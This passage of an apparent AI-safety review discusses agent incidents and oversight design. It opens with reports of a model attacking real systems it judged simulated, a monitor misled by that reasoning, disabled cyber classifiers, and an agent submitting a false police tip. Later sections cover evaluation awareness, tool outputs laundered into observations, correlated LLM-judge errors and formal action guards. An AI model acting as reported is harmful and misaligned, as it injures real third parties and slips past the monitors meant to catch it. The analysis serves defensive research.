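Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, so monitoring is still useful as a second barrier. But a monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation is not an independent check. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's separate classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, but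 testers switch these classifiers off because they would also block the exercise.

Some tasks also need the live internet. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later disclosure by Anthropic. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to perform example tasks on random web pages, and the model submitted a false tip through a form on a police page about an unsolved homicide. The police say the tip went to spam. Anthropic has since moved some such evaluations offline and restricted its web tools, but an assistant that fills in forms for customers needs access to real websites.

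### Training a model to be slow to call a situation unreal

In cases like these, more depends on the model's own caution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, so that a model can work out the right action when no rule anticipates the situation. This approach is flexible, but it requires the model to understand its situation accurately. Mythos 5 wrote that attacking the real registry would be wrong, and then decided that the registry wasn't real. Better values would not have corrected that mistake. It might have helped if the model had a habit of treating a system as real until there was strong evidence that it wasn't, and of asking how much harm an action would do if the system were real.

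Anthropic points out that a model that is unsure whether it is in a simulation may lean towards assuming that it is, because many of its training environments are simulations. During training, Mythos 5 occasionally excused reckless acts on fake websites by saying, correctly, that the websites were simulated. These cases made up about 0.025% of its training episodes, and Anthropic has not established that they caused the later attack.

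Some evidence suggests that different training helps. Anthropic built exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

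Newer models also do better, but not well enough to replace isolation. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so an ordinary test would probably give lower rates. Even a 1% rate would mean many attacks over thousands of runs with an open connection. It makes sense to seal the environment wherever the task allows, and to rely on the model's disposition for connections that must stay open.

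### When a model recognises a test

Researchers also worry about the converse mistake, in which testers draw the wrong conclusion because a model has correctly recognised a test. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave worse in ordinary use, and the developer would then overestimate its safety. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, warned that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, might have weakened the company's assessment of that model's alignment.

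In the cyber tests, believing the setting was artificial seems to have made behaviour worse, since it gave the model a reason to think an attack would hurt nobody. The same was true in Anthropic's simulated version. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action there, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The models were right that the situation was fake, so these results don't establish how they would behave in a real one.

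A developer who wants to predict real harm needs to know how often a model mistakes a real situation for a fake one, and how often it then does something harmful. If a model made that mistake in 10% of real situations and acted harmfully in 30% of those cases, it would cause harm in 3% of real situations. A simulation can help estimate the second rate but not the first, because nothing in it is real. To estimate the first, testers could include some real computers that they own and are willing to lose, and record how often the model mistakes them for fakes.

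## Agent frameworks that record a model's opinion as an observation

When Mythos 5 mistook real computers for a simulation, the command outputs it misread were genuine observations. But if one of an agent's tools is a language model, the program that runs the agent may record the tool's opinion in the same way as a database reading. The agent then receives text that looks like an observation, although no query or measurement produced it.

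### The loop

Many agents run a version of the loop that *ReAct* (2022) introduced. The model writes a thought, then chooses an action such as a tool call. As *SemaClaw* (2026) explains, the program adds the tool's return value to the context as an "observation" before the model's next thought. A thought alone brings no observation, because it changes nothing outside the model. The loop lets an agent correct itself, for example by changing its plan when a tool reports that a file it expected doesn't exist.

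In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, a position paper from January 2026, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar give example code in which the tool is a second model:

1. A user gives a task to an agent that runs on gpt-5-mini.
2. The agent calls a tool named "risk_expert".
3. The tool asks another language model, gpt-5.2, to assess the task's risk.
4. The program adds the answer to the context as a tool result.
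5. The agent reads the answer and recommends an action.

Suppose the task is to install an update on a shop's payment server, and the expert answers, "Low risk, because the server has a recent backup," without having checked for one. This would obviously be a guess if the agent had written it as a thought, but as a tool result it has the same label as a reply from the backup system. The only hints of its origin are the tool's name and its description, "Assesses task risk", which could equally describe a tool that searches a database of past failures.

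### Laundering and erosion

A claim's warrant is the set of observations and accepted rules of inference that support it. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, a step adds to that warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through a tool or another trusted interface and is then treated as strongly warranted, although no such step took place.

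The claim that the server has a recent backup may still be true, in which case the record is wrong only about the reason for believing it. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to the cases philosopher Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which a belief is true and justified, but the justification has nothing to do with what makes it true. A common example is someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Unlike Gettier's cases, which depend on luck, laundering follows from how the program handles every tool result.

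They explain laundering by a more general principle, warrant erosion. Summarising, paraphrasing or otherwise interpreting a claim doesn't automatically preserve its connection to the facts. For example, a model might summarise a log entry recording that a backup started on 3 March as "backed up on 3 March". The log doesn't support that summary, since the backup may have failed halfway.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured a related loss in a chain of models that analysed company finances. Each model received only the previous model's text, with no sources. In one example, a false figure of $71.2 billion for the cost of goods replaced the true $63.1 billion, and later models restated it in confident prose. Checking the text at the end of the chain reduced the survival rate of false claims only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the rewriting had removed the details that a checker needed.

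### The self-licensing theorem

Self-licensing means that a system raises the standing of its own claim by way of another claim that it generated. Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem states that this is inevitable under three assumptions:

1. The program treats the agent's statements and the tools' results as claims of one type, which it can use interchangeably.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
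3. It decides whether the agent may assert a claim outright, assert it with conditions, or not assert it at all, and text from a language model can influence this decision.

In the proof, the agent writes a claim $p_1$, "The update is safe to install." The tool passes $p_1$ to the expert model, which returns $p_2$, "Low risk." The second assumption makes $p_2$ an observation, and the third allows it to be used in deciding whether the agent may assert $p_1$. One language model's claim then gets its status from another's, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular. Replacing the expert with a better model wouldn't change this, because the better model's answer would still be generated text.

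The theorem assumes that a program counts a model's text as an observation and lets that text decide what the agent may assert, which is already most of the conclusion. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that such a theorem needs no experiment, but for the same reason it can't show how many agents meet the assumptions or how often they go wrong. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because the proof needs a tool that contains a second model, which is not among the three assumptions. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose only tool is a thermometer.

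The word "circular" is harder to defend. A claim that supports itself is circular, but $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from different models and are only claims of the same kind. Two witnesses' statements in court are also claims of the same kind, and the second is worthless as confirmation only if that witness heard about the event from the first instead of seeing it. Under the first assumption, a thermometer's reading also belongs to the same type as the agent's claims, so sharing a type can't be what makes the support circular. The source of the expert's information matters more. In the payment server example, the expert had no information about the backup except what the agent sent it.

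The theorem also leaves open whether an agent gives a sentence more weight because it arrived as a tool result. The example code only adds the expert's answer to the context, without rating it. Experiments on how models treat their sources make this effect plausible, though they didn't test this exact case. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned between 45% and 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that six models could detect fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation. When the models combined several sources, they gave impossible confidence intervals the same weight as valid ones, as long as the text read like a competent analysis.

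### Observers, computations and generators

Romanchuk and Bondar would fix this by giving each tool a class when a developer adds it to the system. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator produces new claims, and every language model belongs in this class. Only the results of observers and computations can count as observations.

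Suppose it is 22 March and the shop requires a backup less than seven days old before any update. With two more tools, the agent's record would change as follows:

| Tool | Result | Usual record | Record with classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk expert (generator) | "Low risk, because the server has a recent backup" | Observation | Hypothesis with weak warrant |
| Backup log query (observer) | Last backup on 3 March | Observation | Observation |
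| Date calculator (computation) | Backup is 19 days old | Observation | Result derived from an observation |

In the usual record, the agent has to choose between a reassuring expert and an old date that appear to have equal standing. With the classes, the program can refuse to let it assert that the update is safe on the expert's word alone. The expert's answer is still useful, because it mentions the backup and so suggests what to look up. (The sample function in the paper would mark the 19 days as weak, because it gives strong warrant only to confirmed observers. This contradicts the paper's own definition of a computation.)

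The classes place too much trust in observers, since a database can be out of date or contain a model's own claims. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft specification for signing the data that agents receive, describes how an agent could unintentionally exploit this by writing a claim to a trusted database, querying the database later, and getting its own claim back with a valid signature. A program that searched a formal model of the system found this loop in three steps. When the agent had no way to influence the database, the program explored 286 states without finding the loop.

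The draft proposes giving the agent read-only access, giving no warrant to data that the same agent wrote, or having an institution review the data before anyone can query it. The second remedy would still let two agents vouch for each other through a shared database. Bondar also lists inaccurate sources among the problems that signatures can't prevent. A companion draft, *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), likewise evaluates an agent's statements by their form and grounding, "independent of semantic truth".

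The classes may be too strict for generators. A second model might report, from its training text, that this update had crashed other servers. It might also detect that a backup from 3 March breaks the seven-day rule. Detecting this could stop a bad update, but it adds no warrant under Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions because the date and the rule were already in the record. Romanchuk and Bondar deliberately ignore how good the generator is, because quality doesn't turn a claim into an observation. A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore gets the same "weak" label as one that is right half the time. Their reason is correct, but a model with a measured error rate on similar questions can still provide evidence, as a reliabilist would expect.

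### When a second model helps

Romanchuk and Bondar draw the further conclusion that using one language model to judge another is "structurally unsound" unless the system distinguishes the kinds of claim. If this meant that a second model can't improve accuracy, experiments would refute it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models that solved problems and checked solutions. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

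$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{solver's accuracy}$$

Suppose the solver is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.947$$

and the gain is nearly 15 percentage points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to about 2 points, and at 90% it is zero. A checker therefore helps only to the extent that it rejects the solver's mistakes more often than its correct answers.

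Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions.

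Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual recall. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything a checker needs to find a mistake, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. The age of a backup is such a fact, so asking a model for a second opinion would probably add little if it couldn't read the log.

### When models share their errors

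Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges others will accept the mistakes it shares with them, and the judges in this study overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

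Judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large Qwen model that judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after adjusting for accuracy.

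Adding more judges doesn't remove shared errors. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.206) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. This number measures information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. To measure that, Hossain and colleagues had panels choose the better of two responses on a general test and a safety test:

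| Panel | General test: average judge | Majority vote | Safety test: average judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| All of these and three Gemini models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

Voting among the three leading models raised the score by about one point on the general test and lowered it by about three on the safety test. The safety test had only 300 pairs of responses, so chance may explain some of the drop. The mixed panel gained most over its average member, because the small models' errors were only weakly correlated with the large models' errors. But on the general test it scored slightly lower than the three leading models voting alone.

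*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares a panel with its best member rather than its average one. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on one set of questions, and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires already having the answers. Each "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

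On the first set, a single judge was right about 68% of the time, while the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but it would almost never be wrong if the judges' errors were independent. Using a different kind of judge may not make the errors independent, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

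New observations can make a judge's verdict more independent than extra votes can. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges tools for checking answers against outside evidence. Their judgements often improved, most clearly on difficult code but also on long factual answers. Results on advanced mathematics were mixed. Similarly, one judge with access to the backup log could discover the 19-day gap, which nine judges without access could only guess at.

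### Labels that a program enforces

A label is useful only if it stays with the claim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs. Typically, an agent recorded a false belief, sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. If the risk expert's answer loses its "generator" label at the first of these steps, an agent at the fifth cannot tell it from a reading of the log.

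The wording of a label also matters. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that models were more cautious when a claim was marked as unverified than when the label stated only who had made it. But developers can't assume that a model will use accurate labels well. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), telling two models that a claim was verified or retrieved didn't make them better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

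Having the program enforce the label is therefore safer than leaving it to the model. The program can block the update until an observer has returned a recent backup date, however persuasive the expert's answer is. An investigator can later trace the label to the query that supported the decision and check whether three apparent confirmations all came from one source. But a result labeled "observer" would also let the update go ahead if the log recorded a recent backup that nobody could restore, and someone would have to try restoring the backup to find that out.

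## The passport agent: formal conditions for relying on a message

A correct observation can stop supporting a decision when the world changes. Suppose the shop's agent reads the backup log on Monday and finds a backup from Sunday, but somebody deletes that backup on Tuesday. Monday's reading is still in the agent's context with the right label, but it is no longer a good reason to install the update.

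*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) sets out formal conditions for relying on a message. In its example, an app helps a user called Oma renew a passport. An agent checks the form, Oma edits a field, and the old "passed" message stays in the context. The title, "This is not a pipe", is the caption of René Magritte's painting of a pipe. Likewise, a message that a form is complete only represents the form, which may be incomplete.

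### The trace, event by event

The app records events in a list called the trace. Let $d_0$ be the draft that the agent checked and $d_1$ the draft after Oma's edit. Each of the app's own actions takes effect only if a guard accepts it, but the guard has no control over what Oma does.

| Time | Event | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Oma chooses the UK renewal route | No control |
| 1 | The app checks the picture for $d_0$, and it passes | Accepts |
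| 2 | The app checks the form for $d_0$, and it passes | Accepts |
| 3 | Oma confirms $d_0$ | No control |
| 5 | The app asks to mark $d_0$ as ready | Accepts |
| 6 | Oma edits the form, creating $d_1$, but the trace doesn't show it yet | No control |
| 7 | The app observes the edit and records it | Accepts |
| 9 | The app asks to mark $d_1$ as ready, citing the events from times 0 to 3 | Rejects |

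A witness is a recorded event that a request cites as evidence. Oma edited the form after the form check, so the check is a stale witness and the guard rejects the last request.

The old message is still true, since the form did pass its check at time 2, but after the edit the message is no longer evidence that the app may act now. *PACMI* (2026), which concerns agents with long-term memory, makes a similar distinction in its grading instructions. An answer counts as an error if it presents an outdated memory as current, but not if it cites the memory as history.

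Numbering the drafts also protects Oma. A check of $d_0$ can't be evidence about $d_1$, so the guard would reject the last request even without a rule that edits make old checks stale. If the app's messages were just "form complete", with no draft number, the guard would need that rule to reject the request.

### Three knowledge bases and four statuses

Alglave and Cousot judge a message against three knowledge bases, each consisting of facts and rules for deriving more facts:

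- Accepted domain knowledge, $K_U$, contains what the app's designers accept about passport renewal. One rule is that a draft is ready if its picture is OK, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it.
- The source-derived base, $K_S$, contains facts extracted from selected sources, such as official guidance and the records of the picture, the form and the confirmation.
- The effective base, $K_E$, contains the messages in the agent's selected context, with rules for producing further messages from them.

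A claim $c$ has one of four statuses in a knowledge base, depending on whether the base derives $c$, its negation, both or neither. The philosopher Nuel Belnap described a four-valued logic of this kind in 1977.

| Status | Derives $c$ | Derives not-$c$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified (+) | Yes | No | "$d_0$ is ready" at time 5 |
| Refuted (−) | No | Yes | "The scan is readable", when the only record describes it as unreadable |
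| Both (±) | Yes | Yes | "The scan is readable", when two records disagree |
| Neither (?) | No | No | "$d_1$ is ready" at time 9 |

The difference between "refuted" and "neither" affects what the app does next. Oma may only have corrected a spelling mistake, so $d_1$ could be fine. Nothing refutes the claim that it is ready, so the app needs to run a new check rather than ask Oma to fix something.

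Every message in the context automatically counts as a fact in $K_E$, but this shows only that the agent has the message. At time 9, "$d_1$ is ready" is therefore justified in $K_E$, while the matching claims in $K_S$ and $K_U$ have the status "neither".

The same mismatch can occur without an edit. In another branch of the example, a neural network receives the context from time 5 and may return either "$d_0$ is ready" or "$d_1$ is ready". The second message follows from a deliberately faulty rule in $K_E$ that ignores draft numbers. Both messages are justified in $K_E$, but the other two bases support only the first, so the guard accepts the first and rejects the second. A check that used only the agent's context could not distinguish the two messages.

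### What a message denotes and what it asserts

A message denotes the claims it could stand for, and it asserts the ones the app uses it to make. Suppose Oma uploads two scans of a passport, one clear and one too blurred to read, and the app reduces both to the same thumbnail. The thumbnail message then denotes two claims, that the clear scan is readable and that the blurred scan is readable. The app's designers have to specify which of these it asserts.

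The denotation also limits what a message can convey. "Readiness checks passed" denotes only that the app's own checks passed for the current draft, not that Oma has given permission to submit the application.

Let $s$ be the source item that message $m$ denotes, meaning the group of claims that the app stores as one. The message makes claim $c$ reliably if

$$\text{Asserts}(m,c) \;\wedge\; K_E \vdash^+ m \;\wedge\; K_S \vdash^+ s \;\wedge\; K_U \vdash^+ c \;\wedge\; \text{Supports}(s,c)$$

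The symbol $\vdash^+$ means "justifies and does not refute". The conditions are that the message asserts the claim, all three knowledge bases give positive results, and the source item supports this particular claim. Without the last condition, a thumbnail made from the clear scan could count as support for the claim about the blurred one.

A reliable claim can still be false. If the designers accept a false fact and an official page repeats it, the claim can meet all five conditions.

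### From a reliable claim to justified reliance

Even a true and reliable claim may not permit an action. The app might reliably claim that a draft is ready when Oma hasn't agreed to submit it. Justified reliance therefore requires current evidence, authority and a permitted change as well as reliable claims. Alglave and Cousot divide these requirements into five checks:

| Check | Requirement | Request for $d_0$ at time 5 | Request for $d_1$ at time 9 |
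|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Every claim the message asserts is reliable | Pass | Fail: nothing supports "$d_1$ is ready" |
| Required claims | Every claim the policy requires has a reliable message | Pass | Fail: "$d_1$ is ready" has none |
| Evidence | Every claim that needs a witness has a current one | Pass | Fail: the form check is stale, and $d_1$ has no checks of its own |
| Authority | The necessary approvals are on record | Pass | Fail: Oma hasn't confirmed $d_1$ |
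| Proposed change | The command has the recorded effect, and the policy permits it | Pass | Pass |

The evidence check can be written as a condition on the order of events. Event $e_i$ is a current witness for claim $c$ if the request cites $e_i$, the content of $e_i$ includes $c$, and no later event cancels it:

$$\neg \exists j > i : \text{Invalidates}(e_j, e_i, c)$$

The guard need only report one of the failures. A developer who read "stale form check" and reran only that check would get another rejection, because the request also needs a picture check and Oma's confirmation for $d_1$.

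Enforcing this condition outside the model matters because a model can notice a change and still not act on it. *STALE* (2026) describes a case in which LightMem, a memory system for agents, recognised that a user's situation had changed. When a later question assumed the old situation, LightMem answered as if nothing had changed. In another case, it retrieved newer notes about a desert along with an outdated description of the user's climate, but didn't base its plan on the newer notes. These cases were selected to explain failures, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

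*EA-Graph* (2026) applies a stricter rule to coding agents. It records how well each fact is supported and, separately, whether it is fresh or stale. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the program withholds the answer and lists the code that needs re-examining. It also never classes a language model's output as proven, much as a system with tool classes never counts a generator's output as an observation.

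For code, a program can detect a stale check by calculating a short fingerprint of the relevant lines and comparing it with the earlier one. The same method would detect that Oma had edited the form, but not whether the edit mattered. Treating every check as stale after any edit would be safe, but Oma would have to confirm the draft again after correcting a single comma.

### When the app stores two claims as one

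Apps constantly discard distinctions, for example when they reduce a scan to a thumbnail or a long record to a short status. This can create conclusions that nobody justified. Suppose the app has two rules about pictures:

- If the app has observed a picture, the picture is a candidate.
- If the app has checked a picture, the picture is usable.

Observing a picture doesn't make it usable under these rules. But if the screen shows both "candidate" and "checked" as "picture present", and the app stores only that status, the rules become "observed, therefore present" and "present, therefore usable". The app can then conclude that a picture is usable after only observing it.

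Alglave and Cousot prove that merging claims in this way never loses a conclusion, as long as one counts a merged group as standing for all its members. But it may add conclusions. Let $C(B)$ be everything the original rules derive from a set of facts $B$, let $\alpha$ replace each claim with its group, and let $C^\sharp$ be the result of using the merged rules. Then

$$\alpha(C(B)) \subseteq C^\sharp(\alpha(B))$$

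If $B$ contains only "observed", the left side is {observed, present} and the right side is {observed, present, usable}.

The two sides are equal for every $B$ exactly when the rules are stable. To test stability, we replace each rule's premises with claims the app stores in the same groups. For every such replacement, the original rules must still derive something in the same group as the rule's conclusion. Here, replacing "checked" with "candidate" in the second rule fails the test, because the original rules don't derive "usable" from "candidate". A program can run this test on any finite set of rules, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A rule with three premises, each in a group of four claims, has $4^3 = 64$ combinations to try.

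Merging can also create a contradiction. "The clear scan is readable" and "the blurred scan is not readable" are compatible facts, but if the app merges the scans, it records one thumbnail as both readable and not readable. A developer who saw this status might look for a disagreement between sources when the fault is in how the app stored the scans.

Both problems are precise versions of the warrant erosion that happens when a model summarises a log. But the theorem applies to a summary only if someone can specify which claims the summary has merged.

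An app may not need every conclusion to stay exact. Suppose a second check also establishes that a picture is usable, and each check issues its own certificate. An app that cares only about usability can store both checks as "checked", but it must still keep "candidate" separate. If it also needs to know which certificate exists, it must keep the two checks apart. In general, if $Q$ is the set of claims that need exact answers, the app can merge $x$ and $y$ only if

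$$Q \cap C(H \cup \{x\}) = Q \cap C(H \cup \{y\}) \quad \text{for every set of facts } H$$

and the same holds for their negations. Adding either claim to the same facts must always give the same answers about $Q$. Alglave and Cousot prove that making every permitted merge that meets this condition gives the coarsest representation that keeps the answers exact.

If every rule has at most one premise, a program can find this representation quickly by testing each claim on its own. If rules can have two premises, a claim may matter only in combination with others, so the obvious method is to try every set of facts. There are about a million sets for 20 claims and about a trillion for 40. A single set can prove a merge unsafe, but deciding whether even one merge is safe is coNP-complete for such rules, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

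### What a guard has to observe

So far the guard has had a record of Oma's edit. Suppose instead that Oma edits the form at time 4, before the app's request to mark $d_0$ as ready, and nothing records the edit. The request should now fail the check on the proposed change, because $d_0$ is no longer the current draft. But the trace is the same as if Oma had done nothing, so by the two-worlds argument the guard can't decide correctly in both cases from the trace alone.

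In a slightly larger example, Oma may have edited the form, replaced the picture, done both or done neither, all without a record. The app should mark the draft as ready only if nothing changed. Two services are available, one that reports whether the form has changed and one that does the same for the picture:

| What Oma did | Form service | Picture service | Request passes? | Guard with form service only | Guard with picture service only | Guard with both |
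|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Edited the form | Changed | Same | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Replaced the picture | Same | Changed | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Did both | Changed | Changed | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A guard is sound if it never accepts a request that should fail. With only the form service, the report "same" could mean that Oma did nothing or that Oma replaced the picture, so a sound guard must reject the request. The picture service alone leaves a corresponding ambiguity. A sound guard with only one of these services would be safe but useless, because it would never let Oma finish. With both services, the report "same, same" matches only one world, so the guard can accept the request.

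In symbols, let $R$ be the set of worlds that the app's designers consider possible, $\text{obs}(w)$ the services' report in world $w$, and $A(w)$ the statement that the request passes all the checks in $w$. The most permissive sound guard accepts a report $o$ exactly when

$$A(w) \text{ holds for every } w \in R \text{ with } \text{obs}(w) = o$$

A guard that accepted any other report would be wrong in at least one world in $R$. A guard can accept every acceptable request and no others exactly when no two worlds with the same report need opposite decisions. Worlds that need the same decision may have the same report, so the guard doesn't have to identify the world completely.

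A guard may also have to reject a request without being able to explain why. With only the form service, the guard rejects "same" but can't report that the picture has changed, because it may be unchanged. Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish withholding permission from diagnosing a failed check. The guard can give a reason only if that reason is true in every world that matches the report.

The guarantee depends on $R$. Adding worlds can only make the guard reject more, so it is safe to include some that could never occur, but leaving out a world that could occur can be dangerous. If the designers forget that Oma can replace the picture, $R$ contains only the first two rows of the table. The form service alone then seems to be enough, and the guard will accept an application with an unchecked picture.

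Even using both services might not help. The formula rejects a report only if some world in $R$ matches it and makes the request fail, so it accepts any report that matches no world in $R$. If Oma replaces the picture, the services report "same, changed", which the designers didn't expect, and the guard accepts. Rejecting every unexpected report would be safer. If $R$ is complete, this would not reject any valid request, since those reports never occur.

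### Choosing the fewest services

Services cost money and may collect private data, so a developer might want to use as few as possible. To do so, she can list every pair of worlds that need opposite decisions. In the table, each pair consists of the world where Oma did nothing and one of the other three:

| Pair to separate | Form service | Picture service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing / edited the form | Yes | No |
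| Nothing / replaced the picture | No | Yes |
| Nothing / did both | Yes | Yes |

She needs the smallest set of services that separates every pair at least once. This is a version of Set Cover, which is like finding the fewest shops that together stock everything on a shopping list. It is easy to check whether a given set of shops covers the list, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case. With 30 services, there are about a billion combinations.

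Alglave and Cousot prove that the guard problem is just as hard by turning any shopping list into a guard problem. They create one world in which the guard must reject and, for each item, one world in which it must accept. Each shop becomes a service whose report separates an item's world from the rejecting world exactly when the shop stocks the item. A fast method for choosing services would therefore solve Set Cover too. Both problems are NP-complete when the question is whether a given number of shops or services is enough.

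This result shouldn't worry most developers. With ten services, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations immediately. With more, the developer can repeatedly add whichever service separates the most remaining pairs, though this may select a few more services than necessary. Extra services cost money but don't make the guard unsound. A missing observation is worse, but the developer can detect it quickly by checking whether all the services together separate every pair.

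### Changes between the check and the action

An observation can also go out of date before the action takes effect. A read-after-write check would confirm that the app saved Oma's draft correctly, but Oma could edit it a second later. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to study it in language-model agents. They combined prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes to the checked state, and fusing tools to leave less opportunity for a change between the check and the action. Together these reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

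The problem also affects browsing, because a web page can change after an agent has planned its next click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports that a follow-up study found exploitable flaws of this kind in ten open-source browser agents.

Alglave and Cousot reduce the risk in their software by checking the state again just before an action and issuing a permission that works only once. If the app exports Oma's form, it can't reuse that permission to export a later draft. The draft could still change in the short interval after the last check. To prevent that, the system that stores the form would have to lock the draft or refuse the command if the draft number had changed.

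### What the proofs and tests cover

Alglave and Cousot used three tools, each to check something different. They used Lean, which Mason and Anand also used for their proofs, to check formal versions of theorems in the paper, including the one on merges that keep chosen answers exact. The proofs about how hard it is to find those merges are on paper only.

Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, checked 110 results in the passport example. It showed that the negation of each result contradicted the example's 67,674 basic statements. Removing the rule that the edit cancels the form check changed exactly the three results that should depend on that rule. No program checked that the statements given to Z3 match the example in the paper.

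The third tool is a software library written in OCaml that runs the checks on an app's requests. In one test, it exported Oma's current draft as a PDF and refused to export a draft edited after confirmation. Two checks failed in the second case, so the test doesn't show that the evidence check alone would have stopped it. Another test compared the full set of checks with simpler ones on eight prepared requests:

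| Checks used | Valid requests accepted | Invalid requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data format only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Pattern of recorded events only | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Permission and agreement with the app's actual result | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| All checks | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The pattern check does well in this test, but it matches the names of events and ignores which draft they concern. In the passport example, it accepts a request to mark $d_1$ as ready based on the checks of $d_0$ if no edit is on record. The test provides little evidence that all five acceptance checks are necessary, because with any one removed, the other four still rejected every invalid request.

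Speed is unlikely to be a problem. With 304 recorded events, the checks took a median of 93 microseconds, not counting the time to assemble the data or contact other services. None of the tests used a live language model, and the app has no connection to a government passport service. The results therefore support the claim that the software follows its specification, but they don't measure how many bad actions it would prevent or how many good ones it would block.

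### What the application must supply

The theorems assume that the app's designers have supplied several inputs correctly:

| Input | Passport example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The requirements for a draft to be ready | An incomplete draft counts as ready |
| Interpretation of prose | "Readiness checks passed" refers only to the app's own checks | The app treats the message as permission to submit |
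| Source licences, which specify the claims a source item supports | The thumbnail supports the claim that the clear scan is readable | A blurred scan with the same thumbnail gains that support |
| Policy | Marking a draft as ready requires Oma's confirmation of that draft | The app acts without approval |
| Possible worlds | Oma may replace the picture without a record | The guard accepts an unchecked picture |

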